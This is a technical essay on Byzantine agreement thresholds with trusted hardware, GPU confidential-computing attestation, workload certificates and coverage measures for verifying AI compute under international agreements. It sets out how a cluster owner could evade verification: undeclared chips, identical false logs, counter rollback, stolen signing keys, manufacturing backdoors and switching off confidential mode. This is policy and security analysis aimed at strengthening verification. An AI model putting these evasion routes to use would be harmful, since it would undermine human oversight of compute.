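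The number of nodes can be written as *n* = 2*f* + *h*, where *f* is the number of faulty nodes and *h* runs from 1, when almost half of the nodes are faulty, up to *f*, when exactly a third are. Jaffe and colleagues proved that the number of channels required grows in proportion to *n*³/*h*². When close to half of the nodes are faulty, this is a fixed share of all possible groups of three nodes. When close to a third are faulty, it is proportional only to *n*. The requirement rises smoothly in between, so adding a modest number of channels modestly increases the share of faulty nodes that can be tolerated.

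An attacker will try to split the honest nodes into two groups by having the faulty nodes tell each group something different. For every possible split, at least one channel must link a node from each group with a faulty node that would have to lie to both.

A hundred nodes form 161,700 groups of three, each a possible channel. By Jaffe and colleagues' exact formula, 126,885 channels, or 78 percent of the total, are enough to survive a 34th fault however badly they are placed, though a good design needs only a number proportional to the number of nodes. Jaffe and colleagues also proved that it is co-NP-complete to check whether a given set of channels is good enough, so there is probably no fast method that works for every large network. They avoided this problem by building their sets from expander graphs, which are networks with few links but no bottlenecks.

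The 68 trusted nodes out of 100 rule out 68 percent of the ways in which one node could tell two others different things. But the other 32 can still lie to any node, and they are exactly enough for an attacker to fill the overlap between two quorums when *f* = 34.

*Byzantine Agreement Given Partial Broadcast* (Considine, Fitzi and colleagues, 2005) had earlier shown how larger channels change the threshold in a synchronous network without signatures. If every set of *b* nodes has its own channel, broadcast is possible exactly when more than 2/(*b* + 1) of the nodes are honest. Ordinary links between pairs of nodes give *b* = 2, so more than two thirds of the nodes must be honest. The requirement falls to more than half with channels for three nodes, and to more than a third with channels for five. These are shares of honest nodes, not of nodes with trusted hardware, but here too the two-thirds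 figure depends on the equipment.

The trusted part can also sit outside the nodes. *Classifying Trusted Hardware* separates counters and logs from a stronger class of hardware based on shared memory, which works like a noticeboard that every node can read but where each can write only in its own space. If A and B each write down a vote and then read the whole board, whichever writes second must see the other's vote, so they can't both remain ignorant of each other the way Left and Right do in the proof. With such a board, 2*f* + 1 nodes are enough for the basic form of agreement, and none of them needs its own trusted component, but they must all be able to trust and reach the board.

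Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012) found that preventing equivocation doesn't lower the limit without signatures that third parties can check. For example, suppose there are three nodes, A, B and C. C cannot send different votes to A and B, but its messages contain nothing that A could show B as proof. C sends A a vote for X and sends B nothing. A tells B that C voted for X. B can't tell whether C did so or A made it up, much like Lieutenant 1 in the story of the generals. With a transferable signature, A can forward the signed vote to B. When nodes cannot equivocate and their signatures are transferable, any protocol that survives crashes can be converted into one that survives Byzantine faults without adding nodes.

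### Other tasks

The theorem concerns a fairly weak kind of agreement, in which the nodes must all settle on the same value but a faulty node may have proposed it. A stricter version accepts only values that honest nodes proposed. *Classifying Trusted Hardware* notes that under partial synchrony, this version needs more than 3*f* nodes even if they all have trusted hardware.

A group of 99 nodes, 33 of them faulty, shows why. Suppose 33 nodes report that they favour X, 33 report that they favour Y, and 33 are silent. The silent nodes may be honest but slow. If they favour X, the nodes reporting Y may all be faulty, and the right answer is X. If they favour Y, the nodes reporting X may be the faulty ones, and the right answer is Y. The responding nodes receive the same reports in both cases, and they have to decide without the silent nodes, which may have crashed. Counters make no difference,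 because each faulty node sends every node the same false report.

Other tasks have no such threshold, and even a few trusted machines help. In Tor, an anonymity network run by volunteers, a user's traffic passes through a circuit of three relays. Each relay knows only its immediate neighbours, so no single relay can link the user to the website. In *ParTEETor*, King, Hoak and colleagues (2024) studied what would happen if only some relays ran inside a TEE.

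They examined five classes of attack, most of which need a dishonest relay in a particular position. In a replay attack, for example, the first relay duplicates a piece of the user's data. The duplicate causes a decryption error at the last relay, and an accomplice there learns which user is visiting which site. A TEE in the first relay prevents the duplication. By their analysis, a TEE in the first relay protects against two of the classes, and a TEE in the last relay against two others. Only one attack, in which relays exaggerate their bandwidth to attract more traffic, requires TEEs in all three positions.

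King and colleagues simulated the network with data on 6,356 real relays. When they gave TEEs to relays at random and users chose circuits as they do now, the share of circuits with a protected first relay matched the share of relays with TEEs. All three relays were protected much less often, since the probabilities multiply, and about 80 percent of relays needed TEEs to protect half of the circuits completely. Tor sends more traffic through faster relays, so it mattered which relays had TEEs. When faster relays were more likely to have them, TEEs on 23 percent of relays protected the first position in half of the circuits, and TEEs on 44 percent protected all three positions in more than half. When slow relays were more likely to have them, more than 80 percent of relays needed a TEE before half of the circuits contained at least one.

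Users can protect themselves better by insisting on relays with TEEs. King and colleagues estimate that with only 10 percent of relays equipped, users could be protected from two classes of attack at about the speed of Tor today. Their simulation assumed that TEEs don't slow relays down, and a TEE doesn't stop somebody who watches the network from outside the relays. Choosing from fewer relays also leaves fewer possible circuits, which reduces privacy, although they found that the remaining choice was comparable to that in earlier versions of Tor.

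Unlike in agreement, one user's circuit doesn't have to be consistent with anyone else's, so there are no two quorums that a dishonest node could tell different things.

Fair exchange is an intermediate case. *LucidiTEE* (Sinha, Gaddam and Kumaresan, 2019) describes a system in which several parties compute on their private data under agreed rules. The system must be fair, meaning that if any party receives the output, all the honest parties must receive it too. Fair computation is possible with TEEs at only *t* of the *n* parties, where *t* is the largest number that may be corrupt, provided that each of those *t* shares a blockchain with every other party. If at most 20 of 100 parties may be corrupt, 20 TEEs are enough, but if 90 may be corrupt, 90 are needed. The requirement therefore depends on how many parties may be corrupt, not on a fixed fraction of the total. This approach also shifts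 some of the difficulty to the computers that maintain the blockchain, which must themselves reach agreement.

### The dispute over fully trusted groups

At the theorem's other end point, every node has a trusted component and 2*f* + 1 nodes are enough. *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues, 2023) argues that the drawbacks of such groups outweigh the benefits. It proposes keeping 3*f* + 1 nodes and using only the leader's trusted counter, much as SACZyzzyva does. In tests with 97 nodes, its protocols had up to 185 percent higher throughput than designs with 2*f* + 1.

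Bessani, Correia and colleagues (2023) replied point by point in *Vivisecting the Dissection*. Several of them had designed protocols of the kind being criticized, so they had a stake in the answer.

Among other objections, Gupta and colleagues argue that a client may never get enough replies to accept a result. Suppose two of five nodes are faulty, and one of those two is the leader. The leader sends a request only to the other faulty node and one honest node. Three nodes are enough to commit the request, so the honest node carries it out and replies to the client, while the two faulty nodes stay silent. The client needs three matching replies, because two could be false, but it receives only one. The other two honest nodes notice that something is wrong and ask for a new leader, but that also takes three votes, and they have only two.

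Bessani and colleagues accept that this is a real problem and add that some protocols with 3*f* + 1 nodes have it too. They propose that each node that reaches a decision forward it to the others with proof. If the nodes handle requests in batches of 500, this adds 2 percent more messages per request when *f* = 10 and 5 percent when *f* = 30. The increase in bandwidth can be far larger. For small requests of 256 bytes, it is 10 percent when *f* = 10 but 89 percent when *f* = 30, unless the nodes use a technique that combines many signatures into one.

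Another objection is that trusted counters force nodes to work on one request at a time. A counter only goes up, so a node that has certified request 8 can't then certify request 7. Bessani and colleagues answer that this limit comes from giving each node a single counter, and that existing designs run several in parallel. They also calculate that a leader uses 50 percent more bandwidth to reach 3*f* + 1 nodes than to reach 2*f* + 1. They suspect that Gupta and colleagues never pushed the network to its capacity, where the difference would have shown.

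Bessani and colleagues also raise a doubt about the rival protocols. The published description doesn't make clear how nodes know which of a leader's counters is the current one. A dishonest leader able to start a second counter could give two requests the same number. They don't go as far as saying that the protocols are unsafe. They have the stronger argument on replies and parallel work, because Gupta and colleagues had presented what look like problems with particular implementations as limits of the 2*f* + 1 design.

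The objection about rollback is harder to dismiss. The owner of a machine may be able to restore its trusted component to an earlier saved state. If this resets a counter from 41 to 40, the component will put the number 41 on a second, different vote. Gupta and colleagues show how this can lead a group of 2*f* + 1 nodes to conflicting decisions. They add that hardware known to resist rollback takes tens of milliseconds per use, which is too slow for most of these protocols.

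Bessani and colleagues reply that a careful design can keep the counter and its signing key inside the TEE and never save them to disk. Restarting the component then erases both, and the node counts as crashed until an administrator restores it. An attack or power cut that restarted more than *f* machines could stop the group but could not make it contradict itself.

This deals with restarts, but not with an owner who breaks into the TEE and copies the key. The UpRight formula can account for that risk if *r* counts the nodes whose trusted components an attacker can defeat. A group of 100 nodes with sound components survives 49 faults. If an attacker might defeat up to 10 of the components, the group survives 44 faults, provided it waits for 56 votes instead of 51 before deciding. If the attacker can defeat the component in every machine it controls, *r* equals *f* and the limit is 33 again,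 the same as with no trusted hardware.

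## What an accelerator's attestation proves, and what partial coverage means

The theorem counts a node as trusted if its hardware stops it from equivocating. Attestation on products available in late 2026 instead covers a chip's identity and firmware, but not how much work the chip has done.

### One attestation from start to finish

NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI accelerators, introduced confidential computing on its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This mode extends the protection of a TEE to the GPU, and attestation lets a customer check that the protection is in place. NVIDIA has published only an outline of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100 and comparing it with the company's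 patents. An attestation works roughly as follows:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the chip. Every chip has a different key, and nobody can change it later. A certificate signed by NVIDIA confirms that the key belongs to a genuine GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. It then combines its secret with fingerprints of the firmware to make a second key, the attestation key.
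3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. They lead from the attestation key to the chip's own key, then through a provisioning certificate and one for the GPU model to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, in case somebody has tampered with the one on the machine, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others.
4. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
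5. The GPU replies with a report that includes this number, signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions of the firmware and compares them with the records. If any record doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

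The challenge stops the owner from reusing an old report. Without it, the owner could save a good report, load different firmware, and then send the saved report to the verifier. But the challenge doesn't show where the chip is. A genuine GPU in another building could sign the reply, so the verifier also needs to know which chips belong to which cluster.

Intel (2026) gives a sample result for GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. For each GPU, the result lists the model, a unique identifier, and the driver and firmware versions. It also records that secure boot was on, debugging was off, and the measurements matched.

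NVIDIA makes the chips, issues their certificates, publishes the reference values and, according to its *Architecture Overview*, runs an online service that checks the reports. Intel offers a way to check reports locally, but this still requires reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA. Relying on NVIDIA may suit a company renting cloud servers, but two rival governments would both have to trust an American chip designer. Baker and colleagues suggest that parties who don't trust the designer's reference values could produce their own by jointly simulating a correct start-up inside a system that keeps the prover's code secret.

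### Four claims

A verifier might want an attestation to support any of four claims about an accelerator.

| Claim | Evidence required | Available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a genuine chip | A signature that leads back to the maker's root certificate | Yes |
| It runs known firmware | Measurements that match the reference values | Yes |
| It runs this program | An attestation from the host processor as well as the GPU | In part, for one server or rack at a time |
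| It did this much work and no other | A complete record of use that the owner can't edit | No |

The third claim requires the host, the server's general-purpose processor, because the main program runs there and sends the GPU its instructions. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user had modified the driver, the software on the host that controls the GPU, and was surprised that the attestation still passed. According to the reply, the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the driver itself.

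Intel warns that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. Intel's service combines the GPU's report with one from an Intel processor, which measures the software in a confidential virtual machine, an environment that the host's owner can't read or alter. With both reports, a verifier who knows what the virtual machine should contain can confirm that it started with a particular training program. If that program later fetches other code or data, the verifier will know only if the measured software records it.

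One request to Intel's service can cover up to eight GPUs, so a cluster of 100,000 would need 12,500 requests. None of the results would show that the 12,500 groups were working on the same training run. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin system extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs. The same cluster would still be split across about 1,390 racks.

No shipped product supports the fourth claim. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything its attestation results can contain, has no entry for a number of operations or hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations and for traffic between chips, which a regulator might adapt. But the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that NVIDIA disables its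 performance counters in full confidential mode, because they could reveal what a customer is computing. The most obvious way to measure how much a program has done is therefore unavailable in the mode that provides the best evidence about which program is running.

In this mode, programs can run only after an attestation succeeds, but the attestation doesn't limit how long the GPU runs afterwards or how many jobs it does.

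NVIDIA designed confidential computing to protect a customer from the machine's owner. When a verifier is checking an AI developer, the customer and the owner may be the same company. That company then controls both the program inside the virtual machine and the hardware around it, and the encryption hides its work from the verifier too.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose that chips produce workload certificates, which are signed records of the code, data and models that went into each job. The firmware and operating system would make the certificates, and secure boot would prevent the chip from running without that software. The procedure would have four steps:

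1. The prover loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference (running a finished model). It also declares where in memory the model's weights and the data will be.
2. The system software compares the declaration with what the job actually does. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly pool their results in a recognisable pattern that involves the weights.
3. The software checks that the model, data and code comply with the rule, perhaps by running a safety test.
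4. The chip signs a certificate and adds one to a protected count of the certificates it has issued.

Step 2 is the hardest because a prover could disguise one job as another, for instance by encoding a forbidden model's weights in output that looks harmless. Baker and colleagues offer some ideas for detecting this but consider the problem unsolved. Steps 2 and 3 could also happen later and off the chip. The chip would sign a log of the job, and the verifier would examine the log on a separate, trusted cluster.

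The protected count helps the verifier detect undeclared workloads. If a chip's count is 412 and the prover hands over only 411 certificates, the verifier knows one is missing. Certificates could also state how many chip-hours each job used. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours, so if the certificates account for only 6.5 million, the prover has to explain the other 700,000. A stricter option is to design chips to disable some of their functions unless the verifier regularly confirms receiving their certificates.

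Baker and colleagues also consider clusters in which only some of the chips run the certificate software. The other chips could exchange data without logging it, or a dishonest host could send unrecorded instructions to a compliant chip. They suggest that compliant chips check whether the other chips in their cluster are running the software, or that the main host processor list every chip on the certificate so that the verifier would notice any additions or omissions. These measures protect only jobs that involve at least one compliant chip, because a job that runs entirely on chips without the software would produce no certificates.

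The protected count works much like the trusted counter in an agreement protocol, since a gap in either shows that something is missing. But the trusted counter has a far easier task, because it only has to avoid using the same number twice and doesn't need to interpret the message. A workload certificate is worthless if the software interprets the job incorrectly. A dishonest node also gains nothing by bypassing its counter, because honest nodes ignore votes without a valid number, whereas a trained model works just as well if no chip certified its training.

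### Readiness for a treaty

Ansari reviewed the published literature on 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated each on a four-point scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it is only a concept.

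Remote attestation is near-term if it builds on existing commercial TEEs. Attestation fit for a treaty requires R&D because it would have to withstand a government that physically possesses the chips. Attested workloads, on-chip metering of FLOP and cryptographic proof of training also require R&D. Physical inspection is rated highest among the mechanisms that can verify a prover's claims, as it is currently deployable.

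The ratings are judgements based on other people's publications, and one of the reasons behind them is out of date. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support multi-GPU jobs. Nertney and Mandakolathur had already described modes for eight GPUs in August 2025, and on Blackwell these also encrypt the links between GPUs. Ansari's broader concern about scale still holds, since the largest training runs use far more than eight GPUs, or even 72.

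Progress on the fourth claim could be slow. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If that is right, verifiers will deal with mixed fleets for years.

### Four ways to count coverage

The cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 70 percent coverage if every chip counts equally. But chip generations differ greatly in speed, and operators can use them for different work. Suppose the cluster has three generations of chips, and the oldest chip's speed is the unit of computing power.

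| Generation | Chips | Power per chip | Total power | Can attest? | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | No | Preparing data |
| Middle | 50,000 | 3 | 150,000 | Yes | Inference |
| Newest | 20,000 | 7 | 140,000 | Yes | Training |

**By computing power**, coverage is 290,000 out of 320,000, or 91 percent. This is higher than coverage by chips because the chips that can't attest are the slowest. Coverage by computing power can also be lower. If the oldest 20,000 chips and the middle 50,000 could attest, but the newest 30,000 came from a supplier that doesn't offer attestation, coverage would still be 70 percent by chips but only 45 percent by computing power.

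Coverage **by workload** depends on what the operator does with the chips. Suppose the operator of the original cluster uses confidential mode for inference but not for training. Attestation then covers the claim that a chip runs a particular program for 150,000 of the 320,000 chips, or 47 percent. It covers none of the training, which is probably what the verifier cares about most.

An operator could do this for ordinary commercial reasons. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with confidential mode on and off, on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed, while training lost 10 to 13 percent, all of it from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. Badly configured inference could lose 30 to 40 percent. Confidential mode also disables the tools engineers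 use to find slow code.

For the 20,000 newest chips, a loss of 10 to 13 percent equals doing without 2,000 to 2,600 of them. The actual loss could differ, because Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, and a large training run also sends data between servers. They work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in showing that the loss is small, although they do report the higher figure for training.

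Coverage can change **over time**. If the operator used confidential mode for training only in alternate months, coverage by computing power would alternate between 91 and 47 percent. The average for the year would be 69 percent, but for six months the verifier would have no evidence about the program running on the training chips.

A single attestation shows a chip's state only at the moment it replied. To show that the right firmware stays in place, Baker and colleagues suggest challenging chips at random times, or adding a hardware counter that advances whenever a chip runs without approved firmware.

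Coverage also depends on which claim the verifier is checking. NVIDIA says its fleet-monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can check the integrity of GPUs by attestation. On Blackwell and newer GPUs, it does this without confidential mode. The newest chips could therefore still prove their identity and firmware in the months when they offered no proof of their program. Hopper GPUs can use the service, but not its attestation. NVIDIA describes the service as opt-in and leaves customers to install it.

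Public information about real fleets mostly covers which products have the feature. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for one way of running confidential workloads, includes the H100, H200, B200 and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000, another Blackwell GPU. These GPUs must be paired with particular AMD or Intel processors, so a supported GPU in a server with an older host processor doesn't qualify. An operator also can't set up only some of the GPUs in a server, so coverage for the third claim changes by whole servers. Baker and colleagues name Google, Huawei and Graphcore as other designers that have built or announced some form of confidential computing for AI chips.

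GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists 11 cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's version, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. But neither a product list nor a list of adopters shows how many of the installed chips can attest, or how many have the feature switched on. A verifier would have to get those figures from each operator and check them against an inventory of chips.

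### Nominal and effective coverage

These figures measure nominal coverage, which counts every chip that produces a valid attestation. Effective coverage counts only chips whose attestations the verifier has good reason to believe, and it can be much lower.

Attestation coverage can fall without any attack. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty part of their memory and keep working normally. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and NVIDIA warns that some older drivers treat the change as a mismatch, so a genuine GPU fails attestation. A verifier that treats every failure as cheating will therefore flag honest operators, but accepting memory repair as an explanation without checking would let dishonest operators use it as an excuse.

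Security flaws are more serious because they can affect many chips at once. Suppose each of the 70,000 attesting chips has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming untrustworthy. The verifier will lose about 700 of them, and coverage will fall from 70 percent to a little over 69. Suppose instead that the design they all share has a 1 percent chance of being flawed. The average loss is still 700 chips, but the verifier will lose either none or all 70,000.

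The damage from a stolen key depends on the key's place in the certificate chain. Someone who extracts the secret key from one GPU can impersonate that GPU, though a verifier with a good inventory might notice the same identity in two places. Someone who steals the signing key for a GPU model can create any number of convincing fakes. NVIDIA could revoke the model's certificate, but then every genuine GPU of that model would also fail attestation.

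Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in this kind of hardware. Gu and colleagues cite published attacks on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two host technologies that NVIDIA's system relies on. They also found, and reported to NVIDIA, that the H100 left some control information unprotected on its way to and from the host. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware.

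Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari argues that opening and altering thousands of chips one by one would be uneconomic even for a government, and that a more serious threat is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing, which would affect an entire production run. Inspectors who examined a sample of chips for tampering might catch individually altered chips, but a manufacturing or design backdoor would be harder to detect because every chip in the sample could have it.

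Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, and coverage recovers once operators install it and the verifier updates its reference values. But chips also contain start-up code that nobody can change after manufacturing, and the only complete remedy for a flaw there may be to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

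A verifier can allow for this by calculating how much coverage would remain if the most widely used attesting product failed. In the cluster with three generations, losing the middle one would reduce coverage from 70 to 20 percent of chips, and from 91 to 44 percent of computing power. If both attesting generations used the same model of host processor, a flaw in that processor could reduce coverage for the third claim to zero.

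## Testing the analogy premise by premise

The argument below is a reconstruction of the case for applying the two-thirds threshold to AI clusters. It pairs each assumption that Gunn et al. and Wen et al. make about a group of nodes with its nearest counterpart in a cluster.

1. The accelerators in a cluster correspond to the nodes in a protocol.
2. At most *f* of them are hostile, whoever owns them.
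3. Attestation prevents an accelerator from doing harm, as a trusted counter prevents a node from equivocating.
4. The verifier's aim is a form of agreement.
5. The verifier has a complete list of the accelerators.
6. There is no trusted outsider, and an attacker can delay messages at will.

Conclusion: attestation makes a cluster easier to verify only once more than two thirds of its accelerators have it.

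The theorem's conclusion holds for any cluster that satisfies all six premises. If a premise is false, the conclusion could still be true, but the theorem is no longer a reason to believe it.

### Accelerators as nodes

Premise 1 rests on a real resemblance. Like the nodes in Byzantine agreement, the accelerators in a training run are separate machines that exchange messages and produce a joint result, and only some of them have trusted hardware.

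Nodes in an agreement protocol duplicate each other's work. Castro and Liskov require every node to start in the same state and to give the same result for the same request. Lamport and colleagues knew of only one way to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts, which was to have several processors compute the same thing and take a majority vote. Having 100,000 accelerators all do the same calculation would waste nearly all of the money spent on them. In training, each accelerator usually works on its own share of the data or its own part of the model, so there is no second copy of its output to compare in a vote.

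Counting the 12,500 servers as nodes, instead of the 100,000 accelerators, still leaves the nodes with nothing to vote on. It is also unclear why a node should be a machine at all, since the theorem limits how many nodes can be hostile, and whether a machine is hostile depends on who controls it.

### One owner for every node

To justify a limit on the number of faults, Castro and Liskov assume that nodes fail independently. They say that for this to hold against a malicious attacker, each node should run different versions of the software and have a different password and "a different administrator". In an ordinary AI cluster, one company runs the same software on every machine and holds all of the passwords. If that company decides to cheat, it doesn't have to corrupt 33,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, because it already controls all of them.

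In the theorem's terms, *f* equals *n*. Both inequalities then fail at every level of coverage, because *n* ≥ 3*n* + 1 is impossible and *m* ≥ 2*n* + 1 would require more than twice as many trusted nodes as the cluster has in total. The safety guarantee also has no effect, because it protects only honest nodes and this cluster has none.

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that redundancy gives little protection when a single party can pose as many. Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues (2021) point out in *IA-CCF* that when a consortium of members who don't trust each other runs a ledger, adding nodes doesn't help if the same members control them. One consortium, the Diem Association, had 26 members, so it could have at most 26 independent nodes. By that count, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with one owner has only one independent node.

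*Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus under a Generalized Fault Model* (2012) expresses this more exactly by replacing the number *f* with a list of the sets of nodes that might fail together. If one owner has 40 of 100 nodes and 60 other owners have one each, dishonesty by the largest owner alone can cause 40 faults, which is more than an ordinary protocol tolerates. For a cluster with a single owner, the list has one entry, the entire cluster, and attesting more of the chips doesn't change that entry.

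There are three ways to defend premise 2. The first is that the suspect may not be the owner. This defense doesn't fit the agreements that Baker and colleagues describe, in which the owner is the suspect, but it could fit a company that worries about an intruder who has broken into some of its servers, or about a few employees acting against orders. Most of the hosts would then be honest, and a limit on *f* would be reasonable, although an intruder who finds a flaw in one server may well find the same flaw in all of them.

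Another defence is to define *f* as the number of accelerators doing forbidden work. That number might stay below a third of the total, because an owner with customers to serve is unlikely to use its whole cluster to cheat. But this is a forecast that the owner can prove wrong at any time, and it assumes much of what the verifier is trying to find out. A limit of one third would also be far too high, since 33,000 accelerators running for months could be enough on their own for a large-scale violation under the lower of the minimums that Baker and colleagues suggest.

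The most promising defence treats the trusted hardware as the honest party. If 70,000 of a cluster's 100,000 accelerators had sound trusted components, those components would stay honest even if a dishonest owner controlled the machines. The owner could block messages from as many components as it wanted, and no protocol could then guarantee progress, but the owner couldn't forge their signatures. A verifier could therefore rely on a report signed by one of these components, whatever the other 99,999 machines did.

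A verifier can therefore learn something from a cluster even if none of its hosts are honest. The verifier trusts the report because it trusts the chip's maker, through the chain of certificates, regardless of how many other chips agree.

Shamis and colleagues show that an outsider can use signed statements to identify nodes that contradict themselves, even when every node is dishonest. In their system, the nodes that carry out a transaction give the client a receipt signed by *n* − *f* of them. Suppose Alice has a receipt for paying $1 million into Bob's account, but Bob later gets a receipt for a balance that doesn't include the money. Bob takes both receipts to an enforcer, such as a court, which orders the consortium to hand over the part of the ledger between the two transactions. An auditor replays it and identifies the nodes that signed contradictory statements. With 100 nodes and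 *f* = 33, each receipt has 67 signatures, so two receipts share at least 34 signers. This overlap prevents a contradiction when enough nodes are honest, and it lets the auditor identify the culprits even when none are.

The nodes could refuse to produce the ledger, so the enforcer sets a deadline and penalises members who miss it. The nodes could also rewrite the ledger, but they could not change the receipts that clients already hold.

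This method suits a single-owner cluster better than the two-thirds theorem does. Suppose the owner declares that 20,000 accelerators ran one version of the firmware all month, but the verifier has a signed report from one of them, dated the 15th, that lists another version. The declaration is false whether coverage is 90 percent or 9 percent. But an auditor needs a receipt to start from, and Shamis and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't blame nodes for failing to issue one. If an owner trains a forbidden model on chips that never sign anything, the auditor has no signed statement from those chips to use as evidence.

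### What an attested chip prevents

Premise 3 is most plausible in federated learning, where many clients train a model on their own data and send their updates to a central server. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) describes a scheme in which the server sends each client a new challenge every round. The server accepts an update only if it comes with an attestation that answers the challenge and covers how the training program ran, including whether its settings stayed fixed. Attestation therefore keeps the results of tampered training out of the shared model, just as a counter prevents a double vote.

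Both methods work because a cheating node needs another node to accept its message, but an undeclared training run needs no such acceptance. In a system of 100 nodes with 70 trusted and *f* = 34, a quorum is 66 nodes. Only 30 nodes are untrusted, so every decision needs at least 36 trusted votes. In the AI cluster, the 30,000 accelerators that can't attest can train a model without the other 70,000. An attested chip limits only its own conduct, and its report is no evidence about other chips.

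Designers could build chips that prevent more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses grouping chips into fixed pods with fast internal connections and severely limited external ones, which would make it difficult to combine pods for a large run. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would refuse to run forbidden work at all. Premise 3 would be true only of chips with that feature. If 30,000 accelerators lacked it, their owner could use them exactly as before.

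The theorem also assumes that trusted hardware is sound. Wen and colleagues exclude rollback, as well as side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing. That is reasonable in a paper about voting protocols, but a verifier can't ignore such attacks when a government owns the chips. According to Ansari, there is a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand such a government.

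### Agreement and truth

Suppose two rival governments each send an inspector to the cluster, and the owner gives one a log of 412 jobs and the other a log of 411. This is equivocation in the strict sense, and a trusted counter would expose it. Inspectors need to work from the same record, and to that extent premise 4 is right that verification involves agreement.

But the owner can also give both inspectors the same false log. They can then compare identical copies and agree on a declaration that leaves out a three-month training run. Lamport and colleagues recognised this limit in 1982. They wrote that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that an agreement protocol can only ensure that every processor uses the same value. Their example was missile defence, where the remedy for an unreliable radar is to have several radars.

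Castro and Liskov make a similar point about the clients of a file system. Their protocol keeps the files consistent however many clients are dishonest, but a dishonest client with permission to write to a shared file can still write garbage data to it. The owner of an AI cluster is in much the same position, because the owner writes the record that everyone else then agrees on.

The verifier's equivalent of extra radars would be independent evidence, such as power measurements, network traffic monitoring and staff interviews. Each can help at any level of coverage, and none becomes more useful at two thirds. Lamport and colleagues add that processors with several radars still need an agreement protocol so they all use the readings in the same way. Rival inspectors with several sources of evidence might likewise need a protocol to settle on a common set of readings, but it wouldn't make those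 readings accurate.

Agreement and verification also differ in what it means to tolerate a fault. An agreement protocol that tolerates 33 faults lets the honest nodes reach a common decision without having to identify the faulty ones. A verifier is meant to detect cheating, so it would fail if it tolerated 33,000 cheating accelerators in this sense.

### The list of nodes

The two-thirds figure is a fraction of *n*, so applying it requires knowing *n*. Wen and colleagues assume that every node has a known public key and that no node gains or loses a TEE while the protocol runs. A declared cluster comes close to meeting these assumptions if the verifier has an inventory of its chips.

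Attestation helps with half of the problem, which is preventing owners from claiming more chips than they have. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can pose as many, except under extremely unrealistic conditions. The chipmaker serves as that authority for attesting accelerators by issuing their certificates. As long as the keys are secure, an owner with 50,000 genuine chips can't pretend to have 70,000.

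However, the owner of an AI cluster has more reason to understate the number of its chips, and certificates don't prevent that. If 70,000 of a declared 100,000 accelerators attest, another 5,000 hidden ones would bring the true attested share down to exactly two thirds.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats the list as something the verifier has to establish. To know that the reported training measurements are complete, the verifier needs to know how the cluster was configured and which devices it included. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from the time they leave the factory until they are destroyed.

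Better hardware could make the list less important. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a verifier must locate chips if their owners could modify them, because inspectors or cameras must then confirm that nobody has modified them. If chips were hardened against tampering and ran the checks themselves, the verifier could trust them without knowing where they were. Premise 5 therefore matters most for chips that lack these features, and compiling a complete list of those chips depends on physical tracking and inspection.

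### Outsiders and deadlines

The case for premise 6 is strongest between rival governments. Neither will trust the other's claims, and they may not be able to agree on a neutral referee. The cluster's owner also controls the building and its network, and can blame a missing reply on maintenance.

Yet the verifier is by definition an outsider, not one of the accelerators, and it doesn't need anyone's vote to trust its own equipment. Unlike the honest nodes in the theorem, it doesn't have to decide before everyone has answered. It can set a deadline and count a missing reply as a failure.

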